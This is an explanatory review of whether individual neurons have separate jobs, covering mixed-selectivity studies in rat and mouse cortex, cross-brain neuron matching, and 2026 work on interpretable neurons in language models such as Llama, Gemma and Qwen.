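Researchers still use sparse autoencoders but now claim less for them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, distinguishes six claims that earlier work often treated as one. The weakest is that a layer contains some information about a feature. Stronger claims are that a certain kind of readout can recover the feature accurately, that the researcher has found its actual direction, that the reconstruction can replace the original activity, and that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour as expected. The strongest is that researchers can use the features to predict correctly what the network will do in situations they did not use to find those features. A good description of what activates a feature supports only the weaker claims.

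The Arabic feature does well by this standard, because Bricken and colleagues changed it and saw the expected effect. The survey finds that autoencoder features can be useful for detecting a concept or steering a model in particular settings. Korznikov and colleagues want every new design to be compared with their partly random autoencoders as a minimum test.

Newer methods are meant to describe what a network computes as well as what it stores. Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input using a set of sparse features, and parameter decomposition splits the trained weights into simpler components. Other researchers have gone back to studying neurons directly, although autoencoders were originally trained because neurons were thought to be unreadable.

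## Whether neurons in the brain have separate jobs

A brain region could divide its work among groups of neurons, so that one group tracks the stimulus and another the reward. Alternatively, each neuron could respond to a different combination of signals. Neuroscientists call the divided arrangement categorical, but its neurons need not be purely selective. In the colour-and-shape example, a region with fifty copies of neuron A and fifty copies of neuron B would be categorical, although every neuron in it is mixed. Neurons have separate jobs if their response profiles fall into groups, and experiments on rats gave opposite answers about whether they do.

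### Conflicting results in rats

In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) trained rats to judge whether flashes, clicks or both came at a fast or slow rate. They recorded from neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, represented each neuron's responses as an arrow, and measured the angles between each arrow and its nearest neighbours. If the neurons fell into groups, these angles would be smaller than those between randomly oriented arrows, but they were about the same. Together, the neurons still carried information about the rat's choice and which sense it was using. Their combined activity also varied along different directions while the rats were deciding and while they were moving, which suggested that the same pool of neurons could serve both purposes.

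In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) report that neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that helps animals judge the value of outcomes, fall into distinct groups. The rats performed a task that combined a perceptual judgement with differences in the value of rewards. A clustering program sorted the neurons by their responses alone, and each group's profile matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as the rat's confidence in its decision. The researchers also identified neurons that send signals to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and found that these carried one decision variable. This is separate evidence for specialisation because the researchers defined this group by its wiring rather than its responses.

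The two studies examined different regions during different tasks, so both could be right, but neuroscientists took them as support for rival general views. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a packed session on the question at a 2023 conference, where supporters of specialisation cited the orbitofrontal result and a 2021 study that agreed with it. Lorenzo Posani of Columbia, who helped organise the session, was among those who thought specialised neurons were exceptions.

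### One task across the mouse cortex

Posani and his colleagues then compared 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a single task. Their paper, which *Nature* published in July 2026, covers more than 14,000 units. The first preprint of the study, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes the method and reports results for 13,733 neurons. Stefano Fusi, a leading advocate of mixed selectivity, was one of the two senior researchers.

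The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members all ran the same experiment. A picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn water. The picture appeared on the left in 80% of trials in some blocks and on the right in 80% of trials in others, so a mouse could learn which side to expect.

The researchers described each neuron by how its activity depended on eight variables. Four described the task or its result: the type of block, the side of the picture, its contrast, and whether the mouse received a reward. The others were the mouse's choice, the speed of the wheel, whisker movement and licking. A regression model predicted the neuron's activity from a weighted sum of these variables, with weights that changed over the course of a trial. Fitting a separate weight for every moment would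 have required too many parameters, so the model built the weights from a few time courses that all the neurons shared. The researchers then added up each variable's weights over time to get eight numbers, which formed the neuron's selectivity profile.

In the eight-dimensional space of these profiles, each neuron is a point. (In activity space, by contrast, each neuron is an axis.) Posani and colleagues tested each region for groups as follows:

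1. A standard program, k-means, divided the points into *k* groups.
2. For each point, the silhouette score compared the distance to its own group with the distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the point is much closer to its own group, and a score near 0 means that it lies on the border. The researchers chose the *k* that gave the highest average score.
3. They generated the same number of artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with the same mean, variances and correlations as the real data, and repeated the first two steps on these.
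4. After many repetitions, they calculated how many standard deviations the real score lay above the average artificial one.

The comparison with artificial neurons is essential because k-means divides any set of points into groups. If many neurons were spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in the middle would give an average silhouette score of about 0.63, which might look like good evidence of two types. A single elongated cloud of points produces a similarly misleading score. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, the score was no higher than chance, even though k-means found one apparent group of neurons that depended on whisker movement and another that depended on the side of the picture and the choice.

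### Where the groups were

Only three regions passed the test after correction for the number of comparisons: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area, and the part of the primary touch area that represents the forelimb. Clustering also declined steadily from sensory to cognitive regions, as ranked by their anatomical connections, with a rank correlation of −0.63. A check that used average firing rates in 16 conditions instead of the regression weights gave −0.62.

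Posani and colleagues tested what the groups in these exceptions depended on by removing one variable at a time. The groups in the visual area depended on the type of block, whisker movement, contrast and choice, while those in the auditory area depended mainly on reward and whisker movement. They are therefore not simply the sensory specialists that Hubel and Wiesel found. One visual group combined the picture's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice, so its members shared a job but were still mixed. *The Brain as a Network of Meaning* (2026), a commentary on the *Nature* paper, takes the sensory exception to mean that cells there encode specific visual or auditory properties, but the groups in the preprint do not support that reading. Posani and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that primary sensory areas inherit their groups from several streams of input, which later regions then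 mix.

The exception is also narrower than "primary sensory areas" suggests. Of the six parts of the primary touch area in the preprint's clustering plot, only the forelimb part passed the test for clustering. Even where Posani and colleagues found groups, the groups were poorly separated. The title of a conference abstract on the same analysis, *Weakly structured selectivity and high-dimensional representations across the cortical hierarchy* (2025), describes these results better than a contrast between specialists and generalists does.

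Groups reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from several regions. They left out the three regions that had already passed the test and combined the rest into larger anatomical modules. The somatomotor module, which deals with touch and movement, scored about 7 standard deviations above the artificial data, and the medial module scored about 5. Neither the pooled prefrontal neurons nor the lateral module showed significant groups. Pooling neurons from all the regions that had failed the test individually did produce groups. Regions with strong anatomical connections also tended to have similar average profiles (rank correlation 0.45).

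A region can therefore have a recognisable role without its neurons falling into types. In the statement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Posani compares this to a map of voters' opinions, where districts differ clearly but each contains a mixture of views. According to the same statement, a neuron's responses predicted with surprising accuracy which module it came from. Much of the older evidence for specialisation concerns regions, and the mouse results support specialisation at that scale.

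### What the population could separate

Posani and colleagues also tested how flexibly a linear readout could use each region's activity. They reduced four variables (the side of the picture, its contrast, the type of block and the amount of whisker movement) to two values each, which made 16 conditions. For each region, they merged conditions that its activity did not distinguish. The number of conditions left ranged from 5 in the part of the touch area that represents the nose to 16 in the secondary motor cortex. They then divided the remaining conditions into two groups in 200 random ways and counted the divisions that a linear readout could make with at least 65% accuracy on trials not used to train it.

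This is a version of shattering dimensionality, and in almost every region the readout succeeded on more than 90% of the divisions. The merging does not guarantee this result, since a linear readout cannot compute XOR from the four corners of the colour-and-shape square even though every pair of corners is distinguishable. However, the threshold for success was 65% accuracy, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The score is also relative to the number of conditions each region encodes. Five conditions have 32 possible labellings and 16 conditions have 65,536, so two regions can both be near their maximum while a downstream neuron could read out far more labellings from one than from the other.

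The researchers linked this flexibility to the lack of groups. Identical copies of a neuron add no dimensions, so *k* groups of identical neurons behave like *k* neurons. Differences within the groups add dimensions. For *k* groups at random positions, *M* conditions and a spread of *σ* within each group, they derived an upper limit on dimensionality:

*D*ₘₐₓ = *M* *k*(1 + *σ*²)² / [1 + *M* + *k*(1 + *σ*²)²]

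Here *D* is the participation ratio, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those with little variance. With 16 conditions and four groups of identical neurons, the limit is about 3.0. If *σ* rises to 1, the limit rises to about 7.8. Across regions, the measured dimensionality rose with the predicted limit (slope 1.03, standard error 0.28).

This supports the proposed link between diversity and dimensionality but does not show that the cortex evolved diverse neurons for flexibility. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that randomly connected networks already tend to have high-dimensional activity. Anne Churchland, who worked on the 2014 rat study, helped produce the mouse recordings but did not take part in the new analysis. She gave The Transmitter a different reason to expect unstructured responses: a brain is easier to build if axons do not need precise targets.

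### From "always high-dimensional" to "highly separable"

The preprint's title described the code as "always high-dimensional", which the *Nature* paper's title changed to "highly separable". The new wording fits the preprint's results better. Dimensionality, as measured by the participation ratio, was low in primary sensory regions and rose towards cognitive ones, while the share of divisions that a readout could make stayed high everywhere.

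The main finding about single neurons did not change. In a revised abstract under the old title, Posani, Wang and colleagues put more emphasis on the difference between scales, since neurons formed groups across the cortex but rarely within a region. They also limited the "non-categorical, high-dimensional" code to regions above the lower levels of the hierarchy. By April 2026, in *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, Posani (2026) stated explicitly that separability was maximal once the researchers had accounted for the information each area encodes.

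### How far the mouse result reaches

The researchers tested for groups less widely than the figure of 43 regions suggests. They excluded neurons whose activity the regression model could not predict well enough, then regions with fewer than 50 neurons left. The preprint's main plot of clustering shows only 20 regions. Some regions had so few neurons that the test could easily have missed weak groups. The strong result for the pooled somatomotor module shows that the test can detect groups, but that module had many more neurons than any single region in it.

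The model also explained only 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity on average. Some of the rest is noise, and some may reflect unmeasured variables. Recording errors could exaggerate mixing too. Software sorts the recorded electrical pulses into units, and if it combines the pulses of two specialised cells into one unit, that unit will appear to do both jobs.

The eight variables also limit which jobs the analysis could detect. The pictures in the task differed in side and contrast, but the model had no variable for the angle of an edge, so it could not detect the tuning to edge angle for which the primary visual cortex is famous. The model also had no variable for the animal's confidence, which defined one of Hirokawa and colleagues' groups. The one orbitofrontal region in the plot did not pass the test, but this is a poor replication of the rat study because the task did not vary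 the value of rewards in the same way.

A clustering test that uses only neurons' responses may also miss groups that other evidence would reveal. Biologists recognise many types of cortical neuron, especially among those that inhibit others, and one might expect different types to respond differently. Posani and colleagues suggest that the types may not be sharply separate, citing work on the visual cortex in which neurons' activity varied with their position along a continuous axis of gene expression. Alternatively, neurons that project to the same place, such as the striatum-projecting neurons Hirokawa and colleagues studied, could share a job but be too few or too scattered among the others for the test to detect.

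Fusi told The Transmitter that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, realistic situations, where neuromodulators have a greater influence. His team plans to study different tasks and is working with Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech to find out whether the results hold in people. So far, there is good evidence that most of the tested regions in mice do not have well-separated types of neuron for this task. The evidence is much weaker for the human medial temporal lobe, where researchers found the Jennifer Aniston neuron using a much wider range of stimuli.

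### Matching neurons between brains

In a region without groups, individual neurons may have no special role, each carrying an arbitrary mixture of signals. If so, the mixtures should differ from brain to brain. Researchers can test this by comparing brains with a measure that depends on the neurons' axes, the directions in activity space that each correspond to a single neuron.

Most measures of similarity between populations treat the colour and shape neurons as identical to neurons A and B, because they compare distances between activity patterns or allow any rotation before comparing the patterns. Khosla and Williams (2023) proposed an alternative in *Soft Matching Distance*. If two populations have the same number of neurons, the method pairs each neuron in one with a neuron in the other, without mixing neurons, so that the total difference in tuning is as small as possible.

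Two brains rarely provide the same number of neurons, so the method lets a neuron divide its match among several partners. Let **x**ᵢ be the list of neuron *i*'s responses to all the stimuli in one population, and **y**ⱼ the same for neuron *j* in the other. The squared distance is

*d*² = min Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ |**x**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ|²

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of the match that links neuron *i* to neuron *j*. No share can be negative. With *N* neurons in one population, each has a total share of 1/*N*, and the same rule applies to the other population. For example, if one brain has a colour neuron and a shape neuron, and another has two identical copies of each, the colour neuron can divide its share of one half equally between the two copies. The distance is then zero.

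One version of the method scores the match by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. A second brain with its own colour and shape neurons scores 1. If the second brain has neurons A and B instead, the best pairing is colour with A and shape with B. Each pair has a correlation of 0.71, so the score is 0.71. A measure that allows rotation would give both brains a perfect score.

In the rotation test, researchers match two real populations of neurons, then apply a random rotation to one and match them again. If the neurons' axes are arbitrary, the match score should stay about the same. If it falls, the two populations share more than their geometry.

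Khosla and colleagues made this comparison in their work on privileged axes and found that the agreement depended on the original axes in both vision and hearing. Measures sensitive to the axes also better distinguished competing network models of the brain. The control with recombined neurons in Higgins and colleagues' face-cell study also suggests that the original axes matter.

What such a result reveals about single neurons depends on the recording method. Functional MRI measures blood flow in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. Matching axes in two people's voxels could reflect the same kind of large-scale organisation that Posani and colleagues found between regions. Showing that individual neurons match too requires recordings from single cells.

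Shared axes can also have a mundane explanation. If most neurons fire more for a high-contrast picture, both brains will contain many neurons with that response. A random rotation turns about half of them into units that fire less for such a picture, which worsens the match between the two brains. In that case the axes are not arbitrary, but researchers have learned little about what individual neurons do.

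### Why the axes might agree

Khosla and colleagues argued that privileged axes can reduce the wiring that downstream neurons need. If a downstream neuron uses colour, a single connection to a colour neuron can replace connections to every neuron in a thoroughly rotated population. Churchland's argument about axons concerns development, when random mixing requires fewer instructions. A brain could get both benefits by starting with random connections and refining them through learning.

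The 2026 theorem in *Contravariance Theory* gives another reason to expect agreement, at least in artificial networks. It applies to sufficiently minimal networks with sufficiently hard tasks. A simple example shows how the response of individual units can fix the axes. Suppose two ReLU units produce the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A ReLU unit cannot produce a negative number, so another network cannot use the rotated code as it stands.

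Adding a constant to each unit would avoid negative numbers. But if every unit stays above zero for all inputs, the ReLU never changes anything, and the layer computes only weighted sums. The next layer can then undo any rotation, so the representation can use any axes. The ReLU restricts the choice of axes only when the network uses its cut-off to compute something. A small network with a hard task has little capacity to spare for units that don't use the cut-off. This example illustrates why difficulty and economy could matter, but it does not prove the theorem.

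The brain meets some of these conditions, since firing rates cannot be negative and neurons have thresholds. It is much less clear whether the brain is minimal in the relevant sense, because neurons in the primary visual cortex far outnumber the fibres of the optic nerves. A theorem about minimal networks may therefore have little relevance to the brain.

### No groups, but not arbitrary

The mouse results are compatible with the evidence for shared axes because the two concern different properties of the neurons' tuning. The clustering test checks whether response profiles form groups, while the rotation test checks whether the particular profiles in one brain also appear in another.

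In an idealized population of the orientation cells that Hubel and Wiesel studied, each neuron responds to a narrow range of angles, and the preferred angles are spread evenly around the full range. The neurons therefore form no natural groups, but a second brain with the same arrangement would still match the first neuron for neuron. Rotating the population would replace the neurons with weighted sums of them. For example, if four neurons each respond to one of four angles, one rotation gives four new units that each respond equally strongly to all four, positively to some and negatively to others. The distances between the response patterns stay the same, but the best pairing of new units with old ones has an average similarity of only 0.5 (the cosine of the angle between their tuning curves), compared with 1 for the original neurons.

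If neurons' profiles were random draws from the bell-shaped cloud in Posani and colleagues' test, and that cloud were centred on zero, the neurons' axes would be arbitrary. Rotating them would produce another set of random draws from the same cloud, so two such brains would match equally well before and after rotation. If the mouse cortex followed the cloud exactly, except for an average response common to all its neurons, its axes would have no significance beyond reflecting that average.

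Failing the clustering test shows only that the profiles are no more clumped than points from the cloud. They could still differ from the cloud in other ways, as the evenly spread orientation cells do. Many neurons could also respond weakly to everything while a few respond strongly to particular combinations, without sharp boundaries between them. Such a sparse code can have special axes without having distinct types of cell.

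The two lines of evidence also come from different measurements. Khosla and colleagues compared responses to natural images and sounds, which can reveal far more about a neuron's preferences than eight task variables can. Running both tests on the same cells, with a wide range of stimuli, would show whether a region without groups has axes that recur across animals. If rotation did not reduce the match between animals, that would support treating single neurons as arbitrary much more strongly than the lack of groups does.

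### Reusable parts without dedicated cells

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex suggest that a brain can have separate components without having separate groups of neurons. Tafazoli and colleagues found that monkeys' brains reused the same sets of directions in activity space across tasks. Each set could consist of activity in its own group of neurons, or of a particular weighting of neurons that also contribute to other sets.

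In the colour-and-shape example, one task could use the difference between neurons A and B to get colour, and another could use their sum to get shape. Silencing either cell would so disrupt both tasks, whereas silencing a colour neuron in the pure population would disrupt only the colour task.

A neuron that carries both a rule and a sensory signal may compute something from the combination, such as which response to make. But if the mixing is linear, meaning that the neuron just adds the two signals, it may only contribute to two directions in the population's activity that later cells read separately. Nonlinear mixing, such as a response to colour that changes with the rule, is better evidence of a computation. Even then, the neuron belongs to a dedicated type only if other neurons combine the two signals in the same way.

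## Whether neurons in language models have separate jobs

Researchers can directly test whether the neurons' axes in an artificial network are special by rotating a layer's activity and seeing what the new axes respond to. Two early tests on vision networks gave opposite answers. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons, then did the same for random directions in activity space. The images in each set seemed to share recognisable properties, so they saw nothing special about single neurons. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the parts of a picture where each unit was most active with regions people had labelled, such as "lamp" or "striped", and counted the units that matched a label. Far fewer units matched after a random rotation, although the rotated layer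 was just as useful for classification.

The difference may lie in how strict the tests were. Images that lie far along any direction tend to be close together in activity space, so they often look alike, which makes judging them by eye a lenient test. Even by stricter measures, neurons are not always the most interpretable directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used k-means to find directions in an early layer of a vision network. The top five images for these directions resembled one another more than the top five for single neurons did, though k-means has an advantage in this comparison because it looks for groups of similar activity patterns. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explained the image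 classifier AlexNet more completely and more interpretably than its neurons did. Neurons can therefore be more interpretable than random directions without being the most interpretable directions available.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, a blinded rater in a study by Bricken and colleagues could not form a hypothesis about what the typical neuron did, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most lenient measure. Most researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead. In 2026, several groups returned to studying neurons, using newer models and better tools.

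### What a neuron does in a language model

A language model carries information about each token through its layers in a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which reads the stream, calculates the activities of a larger set of neurons and adds the result back to the stream. In most recent models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream, *g* (the "gate") and *u*, and its activity is

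*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + e^(−*g*))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. If *g* is 3 and *u* is 2, the activity is 5.7, and if *u* is −2, it is −5.7. If *g* is −3, the activity is only about 0.3 in size for either value of *u*. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in two opposite ways, which Cammarata calls its poles. At either pole, the neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by its activity and adds the result to the residual stream.

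### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They measured how much the model preferred the correct verb form to the other one, and compared the sentence with a version with a singular subject.

To find the neurons responsible, they multiplied the change in each neuron's activity between the two sentences by the effect of that activity on the score:

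attribution = [*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*′)] × ∂*m*/∂*v*

Here *v* is the neuron's activity, *x* and *x*′ are the two sentences and *m* is the score. If a neuron's activity is 2 for "parents" and 0.5 for "parent", and each extra unit of activity raises the score by 0.4, its attribution is 0.6.

Ordinary gradients can be misleading here. SiLU is flat at *g* = −1.28, so its gradient there is zero. This suggests that *g* contributes nothing, even though the output is −0.28. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time. RelP treats SiLU as *g* multiplied by a constant, which at this point is 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives the correct −0.28. It also treats the attention weights and the scaling of each layer's input as constants. Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient to avoid attributing the full product to each of them.

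The researchers kept the neurons with the highest attributions, set all the others to their average activity and ran the original model. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, around 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly on sentences not used to select them. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no sparser.

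Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the MLP block's output, where each number is a weighted sum over all the block's neurons. Circuits built from those numbers needed about 100 times as many units. This fits the argument about ReLU units and rotation, because SiLU, like ReLU, acts on each neuron separately, but nothing in the design favours particular axes in the block's output.

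The connections between neurons were less sparse. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections among 1,000 candidate neurons to retain over 80% of the model's preference. A small circuit also doesn't have to consist of interpretable neurons, since 200 neurons could each mix several variables and still be the only ones that matter for a verb.

Better evidence that neurons are readable comes from questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require a model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing any group except the one for "state" altered the model's top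 answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

Some neurons don't fit their group's name well. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". The other 234 neurons also mattered. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

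### Learned features that match neurons

If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, we would not expect a method that learns its own features to rediscover them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders, which replace an MLP block with a larger set of sparse features. They called a learned feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron, usually with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. In the later layers of Google's Gemma models, neuron features made up 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest, but they were much rarer in early layers.

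Neuron features were also more reproducible. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the model. Their results for larger dictionaries are less clear. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, but only 10,500 of these, about half, were neuron features.

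The researchers also compared neurons and transcoders as replacements for the MLP block. The most active neurons alone reconstructed the block's output less accurately than a transcoder did. But after the researchers trained one linear correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoder did. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

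Neurons were much worse than transcoder features at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the feature and the neuron that best signalled the phrase, then looked at the text that activated each one most. That text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. In a Gemma 4 model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

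### "Already clean"

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and other researchers misread the evidence that first persuaded them of superposition. He re-examined the car-and-dog circuit, which he and Chris Olah had found, and saw that no later neuron recovers the car from the combination of dog neurons. He now thinks the network was generalising in an ordinary way, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the original interpretation.

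He also retrained InceptionV1, the network that contained the circuit, with design changes that help deep layers learn but the same model size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judged 99–100% of those in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than taking on unrelated meanings.

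This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's unreadable neurons, but weaker evidence about language models. An image classifier with 1,000 categories needs to represent far fewer things than a language model does, and the networks in Elhage and colleagues' toy models stored extra features only when the features were sparse enough.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Observing these steps during training makes the result understandable, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated triggers, and no one could predict the later trigger from the first alone. Almost any two ideas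 can be linked through enough intermediate steps, so the explanation is convincing only where researchers have observed those steps.

He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. The rise from 1.7% in 2023 exaggerates the change, because the two audits used different models and different definitions of "interpretable". He calls the new audit preliminary and says the numbers depend on which weak activations are counted and how broadly a job is defined. For example, the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict rater might count as separate meanings. When he considered only strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

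### Testing the claim on one model

In November 2026, Cammarata and other Goodfire researchers published more systematic tests. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that divides most of its neurons among many small MLPs, called experts. A component called a router chooses a few experts to run for each token.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But a small rise in loss can represent a lot of training, as Bushnaq pointed out in his objection to autoencoders. If loss falls by about 3% with each doubling of computing power, the reduced model performs about as well as one trained with half as much. That is still far better than GPT-4 with an autoencoder's features inserted, which performed like a model trained with 10% of the computing power, although the two figures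 come from different models and different kinds of replacement.

The researchers then grouped each neuron's firings into "modes", based on which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, mainly responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. This method counts responding to two kinds of text as one job if the network handles them the same way, even if a person would consider them unrelated.

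Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to decide whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when random text served as the comparison.
- A language model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity at each token. In passages with high activity, the simulated values undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that any replacement could undo.
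- Agents wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest, because a vague description can be enough to separate relevant text from random text. Suppose one passage in 100 makes the neuron fire, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that do and on passages that don't. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 495, so only about one in six of its picks would be right. One of the two harder tests is to write text that activates the neuron more strongly than any known example, which requires more than a summary of those examples.

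Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that researchers can understand AI models. It doesn't need neurons in particular to be interpretable, since it also develops trained probes, such as those in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Researchers elsewhere have also found neurons more useful than expected, which makes the general result more credible, but not the 90% estimate.

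### Larger models use more neurons

In inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group of researchers repeated the sparsity test on 23 models. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The number rose in all four families of models without experts:

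| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with readable neurons. A larger model may know more, and each of the 286,000 neurons could still have one job. But nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand a single prediction. Arora and colleagues' circuits were much smaller because they explained only the preference for one verb form over another, whereas a circuit in this test has to preserve the model's predictions in general.

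The group also questioned how sparse Goodfire's own model is. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it runs on every token. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together is more efficient, but staying within the same limit still requires 12% of them.

Using experts may also make neurons look more selective. A neuron in an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it, and those may already be similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

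### What a neuron contributes

Most studies describe a neuron by the inputs that make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and used this approach to answer three objections to studying neurons.

The first objection is that a neuron fires for unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the answer "John" more likely. An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

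This answer partly changes the question. A neuron with a fixed output vector adds the same direction whenever it fires with a given sign, so the design guarantees some consistency. Whether the John neuron is pure or mixed depends on the choice of variables, as in Tye and colleagues' praise example. The description "makes 'John' more likely" is useful for predicting the model's next word, but the neuron is an unreliable detector of text about the Bible.

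The second objection is that a direction's meaning changes from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

The third is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Facts can therefore be distributed in the connectionists' sense even when the neurons that store them are interpretable.

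Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that made a model perform four different tasks when he added it at four different strengths. The effect of a fixed direction can therefore change with its strength, so researchers should be cautious about assigning one meaning to a neuron's output vector and should test the neuron at several levels of activity. Hewitt designed his vector to behave this way, so the result does not show that ordinary neurons do the same.

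Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with other tools for practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons need no extra training, so they are useful when no labelled examples are available.

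### Strong activations and unusual text

Many of the favourable results apply only when neurons are strongly active. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activity is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and their simulations concern high activity. Cammarata's higher estimate also counts only strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the passages that activated a neuron had enough in common to be told apart from other passages. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when it sampled from the whole range of activity. Their weaker activations formed several separate groups of meanings.

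Arora and colleagues' circuits are an exception, because they selected neurons by their effect on the answer, however strongly the neurons fired.

Concentrating on strong activations is reasonable if the weak ones hardly affect the model, and the 2.9% rise in loss suggests this is true for ordinary text. But a small average rise can include large effects on rare passages. Suppose removing the weak activations doubled the loss on one passage in 10,000 and left the rest unchanged. The average loss would rise by only about 0.01%, even if the model behaved dangerously in exactly those passages.

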